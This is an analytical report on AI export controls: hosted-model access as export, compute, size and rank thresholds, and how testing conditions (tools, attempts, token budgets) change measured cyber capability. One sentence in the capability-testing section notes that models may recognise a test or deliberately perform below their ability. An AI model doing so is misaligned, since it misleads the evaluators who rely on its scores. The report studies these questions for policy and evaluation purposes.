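If the laboratory gives the engineer a copy of the weights, whether that counts as an export depends on how the laboratory classifies them. If they are technology, as BIS treated them until it rescinded ECCN 4E091, the copy is a deemed export to China. If they are object code, it isn't an export while the engineer stays in the country. It can reasonably be argued that weights are object code, because machines use them and people can't read them. Looking at the numbers also seems unlikely to reveal anything, but the definition of a deemed export includes "otherwise transferring" technology, which seems to cover copying the file. No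 list entry now names model weights, so under either classification the laboratory would not normally need a licence unless a catch-all control applied or BIS sent it a letter requiring one.

Reading the training code is the clearest case, because it is source code and seeing source code on a screen is a release. A conversation in which a colleague explains how to keep a large training run stable is also a release if the explanation amounts to "technology" under the regulations. Most training code probably matches no entry on the CCL, and the parts that come from public software libraries are outside the regulations. But the laboratory has to check again whenever BIS adds an entry, as it did for geospatial software in 2020.

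In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, Commerce took the view that the regulations apply even when an engineer only sends queries to the hosted model. On an ordinary reading of "release", they would not apply, because the engineer receives neither weights nor code.

The hardest case is an answer that contains technical detail, because the answer may itself be controlled technology. Suppose the engineer asks how to make a bellows-sealed valve that falls under 2A226, and the model describes an unpublished method. The answer appears to count as a written exchange, and the laboratory that runs the model would probably be the exporter, even if none of its staff knew the method. BIS can impose civil penalties without showing that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules.

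The exclusion for published material may not cover a model's answer, because the model may have assembled the method from a hundred published papers, none of which contains the whole. Each fact is then outside the regulations, but the combination may still be subject to them because nobody has published it. Human experts face the same uncertainty when they combine sources, but an expert who writes a few reports a year can ask a lawyer about them, while a developer cannot get legal advice on millions of answers a day.

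This kind of control applies to each answer, regardless of how capable the model is. A weak model that gives the valve method releases the same technology as a strong model that gives it.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

BIS had considered similar questions about rented computers and hosted software in three advisory opinions, its published replies to exporters. In 2009 it concluded that providing computing capacity over a network is a service and not an export, because the provider hands over no item. The customer is responsible for any controlled data it sends abroad through the service. In 2011 BIS extended this reasoning to conclude that the provider didn't need deemed export licences for its foreign network administrators. The 2014 opinion dealt with software that customers use remotely.

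The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises the position BIS held for years. A company could host software on a US server and let people abroad use it without exporting it, as long as those users could not download it and did not receive code, a software licence key or controlled technology. Customers of a hosted AI model fit this description well, unless an answer contains controlled technology. According to Mayer Brown, companies relied widely on the three opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

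The letter to Anthropic nevertheless treated access through an application programming interface (API), which a customer's software uses to send requests to the model, as a release. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) contrasts this letter, which covered every foreign national in the world, with Commerce's earlier private letters on semiconductors, which concerned specific counterparties.

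The strongest argument for Commerce's reading is practical. If a foreign intelligence service can use a model to find flaws in American software, it hardly matters to the victims whether the service has a copy of the weights. That is a good reason to regulate access, but it does not show that the present definition of "release" covers it. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower interpretation, that BIS was targeting the models' offensive output, not claiming authority over AI models in general. This fits the regulations better, because an unpublished explanation of an attack can be controlled technology. But it would justify controls only on particular answers, whereas the letter covered all use, including requests for help with a spreadsheet.

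Another provision might have helped Commerce, although the letter did not rely on it. Since December 2024, a software licence key has been classified the same way as the software it lets someone use. An API key, the code that identifies a customer to a hosted service, also lets someone use software. If BIS put a model on the control list as software, it could argue that sending an API key abroad is equivalent to sending the model. However, the rule seems to have been written for programs that customers install, and an API key does not let a customer install the model.

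### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill went to the Senate's banking committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*, and the Senate has a companion bill. Supporters were still pressing for passage in late June, as shown by *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action.

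The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* would let the U.S. Commerce Department require licences for remote access as well as for exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item from somewhere other than the item's physical location. A foreign engineer in San Francisco who used a server in Virginia would therefore count as having remote access, even though nothing left the country. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules and their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

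The Remote Access Security Act would not settle whether an AI model is an "item", so a developer could still dispute it. The bill's supporters mostly have rented chips in mind. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to his office's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026).

Critics of the June letter can reasonably ask why Congress would need to grant a power that Commerce already had. That argument is limited, because one chamber's vote in 2026 does not determine what a 2018 law means, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. The argument is stronger when combined with the advisory opinions, in which BIS for years read its authority much as Lawler did.

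### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

A court might have settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June 2026 and asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside. The company's product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the company argued it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

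The case was well suited to testing the definition of an export. Legion's developers were in Canada, so the government would have had to identify an item that somebody had transmitted there. The model's weights had not moved, and its answers mostly helped with Legion's own software.

But Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to the company's lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court never decided whether access is an export. Another challenger would also face a procedural obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review agencies. A company must show that Commerce went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that Commerce explained its decision badly.

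### Attaching the licence to the chips

BIS regulates remote use of chips without calling it an export, by applying the licence requirement to the hardware. Under its rule of 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

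For example, suppose a data centre in Norway plans to rent 1,000 H100 chips to a company based in Shanghai. That exceeds the rule's limit, equivalent to about 758 H100s, so the chip exporter needs a licence. If the data centre signs up the Shanghai customer a year after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get the licence. Data centres that already served such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days to get one.

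BIS will consider applications case by case and has exempted the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to the controls on physical shipments. Wiley Rein notes that the rule narrows but does not entirely reverse BIS's old position on cloud computing.

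This is legally safer than the approach in the June letter, because shipping a chip to Norway is clearly an export. But BIS can attach this condition only when chips are exported, so the same Shanghai company could apparently rent chips from a data centre in Texas without triggering the requirement.

BIS could use the method for models when a developer copies weights to a foreign data centre to serve customers nearby. If the weights were on the control list, the licence for that copy could limit who may query the model. The limit would not apply to a developer that served customers worldwide from American servers, so a developer with servers abroad could avoid it by moving its operations back to the United States.

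### Are model weights speech?

Licences for information raise a constitutional problem that licences for equipment such as valves do not, because the First Amendment makes it very difficult for the US government to require permission before someone speaks or publishes. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because the government required a licence before he could publish the source code online. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline and no court review.

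The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its encryption rules, so no final decision followed. In 2000 a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. Part 734 still reflects the old dispute, since it excludes a printed book of encryption source code from the regulations but leaves the same code in electronic form subject to them.

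Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program. The 1999 majority relied on the fact that people read source code and did not extend its reasoning to object code. People don't explain ideas to each other by writing out a model's parameters. But researchers do publish weights so that others can examine and build on their work, and much of modern AI research would be difficult to check without them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

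That is sensible advice for an agency, because otherwise the whole system would depend on an unsettled question. Under the 1999 ruling, such a system would need definite criteria, a deadline for officials and prompt access to a court. A private letter to one company has none of these by default. The objection is strongest when the government forbids a developer to publish its weights. It is weaker for a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access to the model, although customers might claim a right to receive the model's answers.

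### What evaluators can share, and with whom

These rules make it difficult for evaluators to obtain unreleased models, employ specialists from many countries, and write down methods for eliciting dangerous behaviour from a model. According to The Next Web, the June directive cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the two Anthropic models. But under the advisory opinions, a tester in London who only queried a model would not have been involved in an export.

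The institute had another setback in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a Financial Times report that the institute did not get Anthropic's next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, before launch, although comparable American organisations did. Anthropic gave no public reason. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions the June restrictions, but that is not evidence that export law was the cause.

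If a US developer sends controlled weights or source code to a foreign evaluator, the nationality rule still applies. If the evaluator then shares them with an employee from a third country, that is a deemed re-export, which may need its own licence. BIS's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a foreign firm sharing US technology with a worker who is from another country and is not a permanent employee.

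Part 734 is less strict about permanent staff. A British institute with permission to hold the weights could share them in London with a German employee, because Germany is on BIS's list of close partners. If the institute had procedures to prevent diversion, it could also share them with a Brazilian employee who either had a British security clearance or had been screened for ties to embargoed countries and bound to secrecy. An academic visitor on a six-month contract would generally not qualify as permanent staff, which is a problem because the field borrows many of its experts from universities.

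A developer can store unclassified weights on a server abroad without this counting as an export if it encrypts them end to end to an approved standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt them and doesn't intentionally store them in an embargoed country. This exemption is of little use for testing, since the evaluator has to decrypt the weights to run them.

A bare test score is unlikely to count as technology under export controls, because knowing that a model solved 13 of 41 tasks doesn't help anyone build or operate anything. A full transcript is more likely to, because it may contain an unpublished attack method. Elicitation methods are the most likely to be controlled, as some could fall under the entries for intrusion software.

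Evaluators can avoid much of this by publishing. They can also send a draft to foreign co-authors and reviewers first, if they intend to make the contents public. But responsible evaluators often withhold the prompts that worked best, and the draft exclusion does not cover material they never mean to release. An evaluator may therefore have to consider a licence before emailing an effective jailbreak to a trusted colleague in another country, even though they generally would not have to before posting it publicly.

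Agreements with developers can cause a similar problem for university teams. Fundamental research keeps its exclusion when a sponsor reviews a paper solely to protect patents or remove the sponsor's proprietary information. The regulations do not list reviews that let the developer remove dangerous details. If a team accepts such a review, its unpublished results may be subject to the regulations until the developer lifts the restriction.

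## Training compute, model size and leaderboard rank as control thresholds

A government that wants to license powerful AI models without naming each one has to define which models count as powerful. In January 2025 the United States set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In October 2026 China proposed the same compute threshold, with a model's size and world ranking as alternative tests. None of these measures directly captures the harm a model could do.

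### The US entry for model weights

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) created ECCN 4E091, which added the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Control List. An October 2023 executive order had already required developers to report training runs above this threshold to the government. BIS was concerned that such models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and improve military operations.

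The entry excluded open-weight models because officials judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threats, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, an application of the idea of foreign availability. At the time, these exclusions exempted little that the threshold would otherwise have covered. Meta's Llama 3.1, then among the strongest open-weight models, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under the threshold.

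The entry required a licence for every destination, but an exception let exporters send weights without one to companies headquartered in listed close partner countries if the storage site met security standards. The rule also covered models trained abroad. If a data centre in Brazil trained a model above the threshold on chips that the US regulations controlled, the weights were subject to those regulations.

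BIS anticipated that developers would alter a model and call it a new one. Foreign-made weights covered by the rule therefore stayed under 4E091, according to a note, even after further training, fine-tuning or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Separately, data centre operators with a standing approval from BIS could not train a controlled model outside the partner countries. They could fine-tune one there if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵, which is more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

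The same conditions allowed approved data centres to offer a model through an API, and BIS intended to restrict this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. Seventeen months later, in a letter to Anthropic, Commerce treated API access as a release.

No exporter ever had to comply with 4E091. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS formally rescinded it in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. In the 2025 announcement, BIS objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended the countries it had put in a second tier. BIS did not argue that 10²⁶ was the wrong number or that compute was the wrong measure, so the rescission is not much evidence about either.

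### Estimating a model's training compute

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. To process one token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Dense models use all their parameters for every token, but many recent models are sparse and use only some of them. For sparse models, the formula counts only the parameters used for each token.

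The table applies the formula to three invented models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 billion | 500 billion | 33 trillion | 9.9 × 10²⁵ |
| B | 500 billion | 500 billion | 34 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ |
| C | 2.8 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ |

Model A is just under the US threshold, and model B is over it because it was trained on 3 per cent more text. It is very unlikely that anyone could tell the two apart by using them. Model C has more than five times as many parameters as either but took less than a tenth of the compute to train, so a rule based on size would classify it differently from one based on compute.

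The formula is too rough to settle a close case. It leaves out some of the arithmetic and covers only the main training run. Developers now also use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and for generating training text with other models. If reinforcement learning added 2 per cent to model A's total, it would pass 10²⁶. An entry therefore has to specify which operations count, just as the chip entry specifies how to calculate TPP.

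### China's Announcement No. 48

China has a catalogue of technologies that it bans from export or allows exporters to send abroad only with permission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as separate from the country's two lists of dual-use items. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI.

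The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its ability is at a leading world level, defined as a place in the top 10

Rong (2026) gives these tests in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*. The ranking can be based on public evaluations, usage or similar measures.

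Other entries rely on data or use. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Khlaaf and colleagues similarly propose controlling AI through its training data. The draft would also restrict the export of agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks, above certain performance levels, and ban it if the agents were specially or mainly for use in defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI.

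The draft's thresholds for agents come closest to an evaluation result. According to Rong, the draft restricts an agent's planning technology if it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 per cent success on each subtask. These figures are less demanding than they look, because an agent that succeeded independently at each of 20 steps 90 per cent of the time would finish the whole chain only 12 per cent of the time. Whether an agent meets the thresholds also depends on the jobs chosen, since booking 20 hotel rooms is easier than carrying out 20 steps of a network attack. Rong's summary does not specify a standard set of tasks comparable to the ISO test code for machine tools.

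China's rules on access differed from those of the US Commerce Department. Xie and Huang (2026), in *The Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Catalogue*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote a ministry spokesperson on what would count as an export. Installing a restricted model on local servers overseas would count, although a company using its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. Serving customers through an API, a website or an app would not count, nor would providing small versions that run on a customer's device.

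The public could comment until 15 November. Until a revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, and must also register exports they have already begun. Registration covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad and takeovers by a foreign owner. The ministry can also notify a company that it must register some other transaction, somewhat like an is-informed letter. Registration seems to have been quick for at least two developers. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), by ChinaTechNews staff, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

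Rong traces the policy, which covers takeovers, partly to Manus, an AI agent whose Chinese developers moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell the company to Meta for at least $2 billion. China blocked the sale in April 2026. A government worried about losing a valuable company would want to identify the biggest and best-ranked models, even if they were harmless. The ministry also gave safety reasons, but these fit the malicious-code entry better than the three model tests.

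### Kimi K3 and three other models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it passes the size threshold, and one test is enough.

Whether K3 reaches the compute threshold depends on how many of its parameters are active for each token. If all 2.8 trillion were active, training on about 6 trillion tokens would take 10²⁶ operations, and developers routinely use more tokens than that. But Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used only about 3 per cent of its trillion parameters for each token, and training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If K3 had the same proportion of active parameters, Moonshot would have needed about 185 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, twelve times as many as for K2, so K3 may well be far below it.

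K3's result under the rank test can change, because any top-10 place depends on the list and the date. K3 was the strongest open-weight model in the US and British cyber tests of July 2026, but those tests are not a world ranking.

None of this matters for the published weights, because the announcement leaves out technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. Rong applies the draft to K3 and three other Chinese models:

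| Model | Test met | Weights public? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Size | Yes | Excluded |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Size | Yes, for the open version | Open version excluded |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rank | Yes | Excluded |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Size | No | Restricted |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size threshold, but Rong ranks it in the world's top 10. Of the four models, only ERNIE 5.0 would need permission to be installed abroad, because its developer, Baidu, kept its weights private.

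This exclusion is reasonable for enforcement, but it gives developers an easy way to avoid the control. According to CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026), future open releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, which the spokesperson described as close to immediate. A company that could not get permission to license its model to one foreign customer might therefore be able to release it to everyone. The US rule also did not prevent anyone from deliberately publishing weights. Restricting private licensing more tightly than open release is counterproductive if the aim is to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, but it makes more sense if the aim is to keep ownership of Chinese technology in China while Chinese models gain users around the world.

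### The case for counting operations

The best argument for a compute threshold is timing. A developer has to reserve chips and plan the training run, so it knows months ahead whether a model will pass 10²⁶ operations. A capability evaluation can begin only once there is a model to test, and by then the developer may be weeks from release. An agency that uses a compute threshold can ask for security measures before the weights exist, which is useful because a thief needs to copy them only once.

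Compute is also hard to hide. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run this large leaves invoices and electricity records, and many people would know about it. As with TPP, poor testing cannot lower the compute count, whereas a developer can deliberately get a low evaluation score by putting less effort into the testing.

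Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, a commentary from an account affiliated with Chinese state television, defends numerical thresholds on the grounds that companies don't have to guess what the regulator thinks. It also argues that testing a model for safety costs far less than training one, so many institutions could check the risks independently. That is probably true, but it supports a threshold based on safety tests, not one based on training compute, model size or leaderboard rank.

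Training compute can be hard for an agency to check. Anyone with a copy of the weights can count the parameters, but the file does not record how many tokens the developer trained the model on. An official who doubts the stated figure has to examine the developer's records. If an uncooperative company trained the model abroad, the compute figure may be little better than a guess.

### What compute misses

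Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a wide margin of error. If that rate had continued, a developer in November 2026, when BIS rescinded 4E091, would have needed only about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶ in January 2025, and the threshold would not have applied to the newer model.

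Cheaper chips let more developers pass 10²⁶ operations of training compute, including with models that are no longer remarkable. An agency that wants to contain a fixed danger, such as help with a particular weapon, should lower the threshold over time. If it wants only to protect a national lead, it should raise the threshold, as US officials did repeatedly with computers. BIS justified its 2025 control as a way to contain specific dangers, but it excluded models weaker than the best open ones, which would have loosened the control as open models improved.

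Distillation is a more direct way around the threshold. A developer collects answers from a strong model and trains a smaller one to imitate them. In January 2025 DeepSeek did this by training a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 model. The distilled model scored 72.6 per cent on problems from a demanding American mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without R1's answers. By the formula, training the original Qwen model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and distillation added very little. It is not clear that the US rule's note on further training would have helped, because a distilled model has its own weights and its own low operation count, and is not a modified copy of the stronger model.

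A threshold on training compute also does not account for the compute a customer uses when running the model, which can improve its performance. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. With the same training, it scored 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much compute per puzzle.

A compute threshold can also miss small models trained for one field. Evo 2, released in 2025, was trained on DNA sequences and can propose new ones. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold. Its developers voluntarily left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The 2023 executive order addressed this gap with a threshold of only 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but 4E091 had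 no equivalent.

Compute is still useful as a threshold despite these objections, which mostly concern models that arrive later or do only one thing. New general abilities have usually appeared first in one of the largest training runs, so a compute threshold can catch the first model to reach a new level. An export control that delays that model's spread by a year may be worth having. The threshold is much less effective against models that later match it with less compute, and a model can exceed the threshold without being dangerous.

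Model size has fewer advantages as a threshold. It is the easiest of the three measures to check, but also the easiest to avoid. A developer can stay under a 2 trillion parameter threshold by choosing 1.9 trillion, with little loss, whereas Nvidia had to slow the A100's links to make the export-compliant A800. Making a model sparser also raises its parameter count without raising the computation per token, so the threshold restricts sparse designs more than it restricts ability.

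### Rank as a legal threshold

The rank test covers small models that perform unusually well, whether through better methods, distillation or luck. It also needs no revision, because the top 10 changes as new models are released. The Chinese ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but it would have to revise the other two thresholds manually.

Leaderboard rank is a troublesome threshold because it depends on what other companies release. Suppose a Chinese developer has a closed model in tenth place, below both of the other thresholds, and applies for permission to install it at a bank in Dubai. If an American company releases a better model while officials consider the application, the Chinese model drops to eleventh and no longer needs permission, although neither the model nor the bank has changed. The developer might not have needed to apply if it had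 waited a month.

A model can also become controlled because models ranked above it are withdrawn. When Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June 2026, the models below them would have moved up in any ranking based on current usage. Under the Chinese draft, an American licensing decision could therefore have put a Chinese model under Chinese control, an effect that a list entry for valves cannot have.

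The exclusion in 4E091 for closed models weaker than the best open ones was also relative, so a competitor's release could have changed an item's status. But it had a better justification than the rank test, because a stronger open-weight model gives foreign buyers a real substitute and makes controlling the weaker one pointless. A Chinese model can fail the rank test when a closed model, whose weights no foreign buyer can get, pushes it out of the Chinese top 10, even if it is still the best one that a foreign company could install on its own servers.

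An exporter would also need to know which ranking to use. Public evaluations test different skills and often disagree, and differences near tenth place can be smaller than the margin of error. A developer may have several versions of one model near the top, so which models make the top 10 depends on whether those versions count as one entry. A ranking by number of users could include a cheap, popular chatbot and leave out a much more capable model that only a few security companies are allowed to use.

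Developers also have some control over their own rank. In April 2025 Meta reached second place on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The downloadable version did much worse when the site tested it. Meta wanted a high rank, as developers usually do, but a developer that wanted to stay out of the catalogue could submit a weak version or none. Few outsiders could correct the ranking while the model stayed private.

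The ministry could remove much of exporters' uncertainty about which models are controlled by publishing its own dated list, perhaps every three months, and keeping each model's status fixed until the next one. But a top-10 list always has ten models on it, however dangerous or harmless they are. It would leave out the model in thirtieth place even if that model could break into a hospital's network.

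## Why a model's dangerous capability depends on how it is tested

Training compute, model size and leaderboard rank are only rough indicators of what a model can do. An agency could instead test models directly and require a licence for those that can, for example, break into a computer network. But a test shows only what a model did under the conditions the testers chose, and a model that failed may succeed under different conditions.

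### Capability under stated conditions

A model's performance on a test depends on its instructions, its tools and when the testers stop it, although people usually speak of a capability as something a model either has or lacks. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This definition is hard to apply because it is less clear what trying means for a model than for a student, whom an examiner can ask to do their best.

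A definition that an agency could use has to include those conditions. Call the model M, the elicitation method E and the budget B, which may limit attempts, tokens, time or money. The model's elicited capability on a task is its probability of success under those conditions:

p(M, E, B)

The most that anyone could get from the model on that budget is the highest value over all elicitation methods, including methods nobody has invented yet:

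best p(M, B) = maximum of p(M, E, B) over all E

Testers can try only a few methods, so their result is a lower bound on what the model can do, apart from chance variation. Completing an attack in a test shows that the model can carry out that attack, which can be enough to place it above a threshold. A failure places the model below the threshold only under the conditions tested. Models may also recognise a test or perform below their ability, which is another reason to treat a low score as a lower bound.

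The lower bound holds only if the success is genuine, since a model that found the solution online has not shown that it can work the solution out. The bound also applies only to the test environment, which may be easier than the real world. The report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), argues that cyber assessments now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter attacks, because models have outgrown simpler settings. A model that breaks into an undefended simulation might fail against a company with a competent security team.

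*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI evaluation, describes a capability claim without its elicitation details as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) often states the main test conditions as part of the result. One of its charts from May 2026 shows the length of cyber task that each model completes with 80 per cent reliability, on a named set of tasks, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With these conditions stated, another laboratory could check the result.

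### Instructions and tools

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve an AI agent with eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, which would cost about $16 at $2 an hour. The agent used an open-weight model from 2024 to solve puzzles from a security competition for high school students. Its performance rose by more than 40 per cent relative to the starting point, without a stronger model or outside information. In one method, the model rewrote its own instructions after each failure, using the record of what had gone wrong, and this worked better than retrying with the original instructions. The model is old and the puzzles were easy, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models.

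Some instructions don't affect how a model performs on a test. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), researchers told an agent that it had a budget of 115,000 output tokens for building a simulation. They then doubled the real limit but left the old figure in the instructions. The agent passed four out of four runs, up from one out of eight on the same two tasks. There were few runs, but the results suggest that the actual limit, rather than the stated one, had been holding the agent back.

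Access to tools can greatly raise a model's test score. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it reported that the model scored 23.9 per cent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. With web search and a program for running code, the same model scored 44.9 per cent. If an agency had set a threshold of 30 per cent, the model would have exceeded it only when tested with the tools.

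How much a tool helps a model depends on the task. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI gave a model a web browser for hacking puzzles. The model made no attempt to browse 74 per cent of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4 per cent of the time. Browsing was one of the main reasons the model improved on biology questions, which depend more on looking things up.

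### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a task in 2 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so it has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who made a single attempt would almost certainly record a failure on a task that an attacker could probably complete within 100 attempts.

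Evaluators use a measure called pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If they have made n attempts and c succeeded, they estimate it as follows, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If the testers had kept only five of those attempts, chosen at random, they would have had a 50% chance of missing the success.

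One assumption behind the 87 per cent figure is that the 2 per cent success rate applies to a single task. If it is an average over 50 tasks, the model might always solve one task and never solve the other 49, in which case 100 attempts at each would still solve only one. A reader can't distinguish these cases using only the average, and so needs the results for each task.

The other assumption is that an attacker can start over after each failed attempt. Wei and colleagues point out that this is possible with a private copy of a program but not with a login page that locks the account after several failures. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach a 75 per cent success rate on professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought someone searching public source code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but that the number would probably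 deter someone who wanted to go unnoticed on a live system.

An attacker also has to recognise success. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions raised scores by 25 percentage points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they didn't. Hackers get this feedback from the attack itself, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Someone following a model's advice on a laboratory procedure may wait weeks to find out whether it worked, and may not learn which step went wrong if it didn't.

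More attempts can even lower a score if the total budget stays the same, because each attempt is then shorter. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, switching to ten short attempts raised the average success rate from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it raised the average only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newest models did worse. Scores could therefore still vary considerably under a rule that specifies ten attempts but not their length.

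### Computing during the test

A model can also use more computing power on a single attempt by working for longer, though testers usually cap the number of tokens it can use. Until late 2025, raising the cap rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, showed that newer models could benefit from much higher caps. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when testers raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

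In those tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, with a gain of 5 to 6 points each. A run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but the total grows quickly when testers repeat many tasks.

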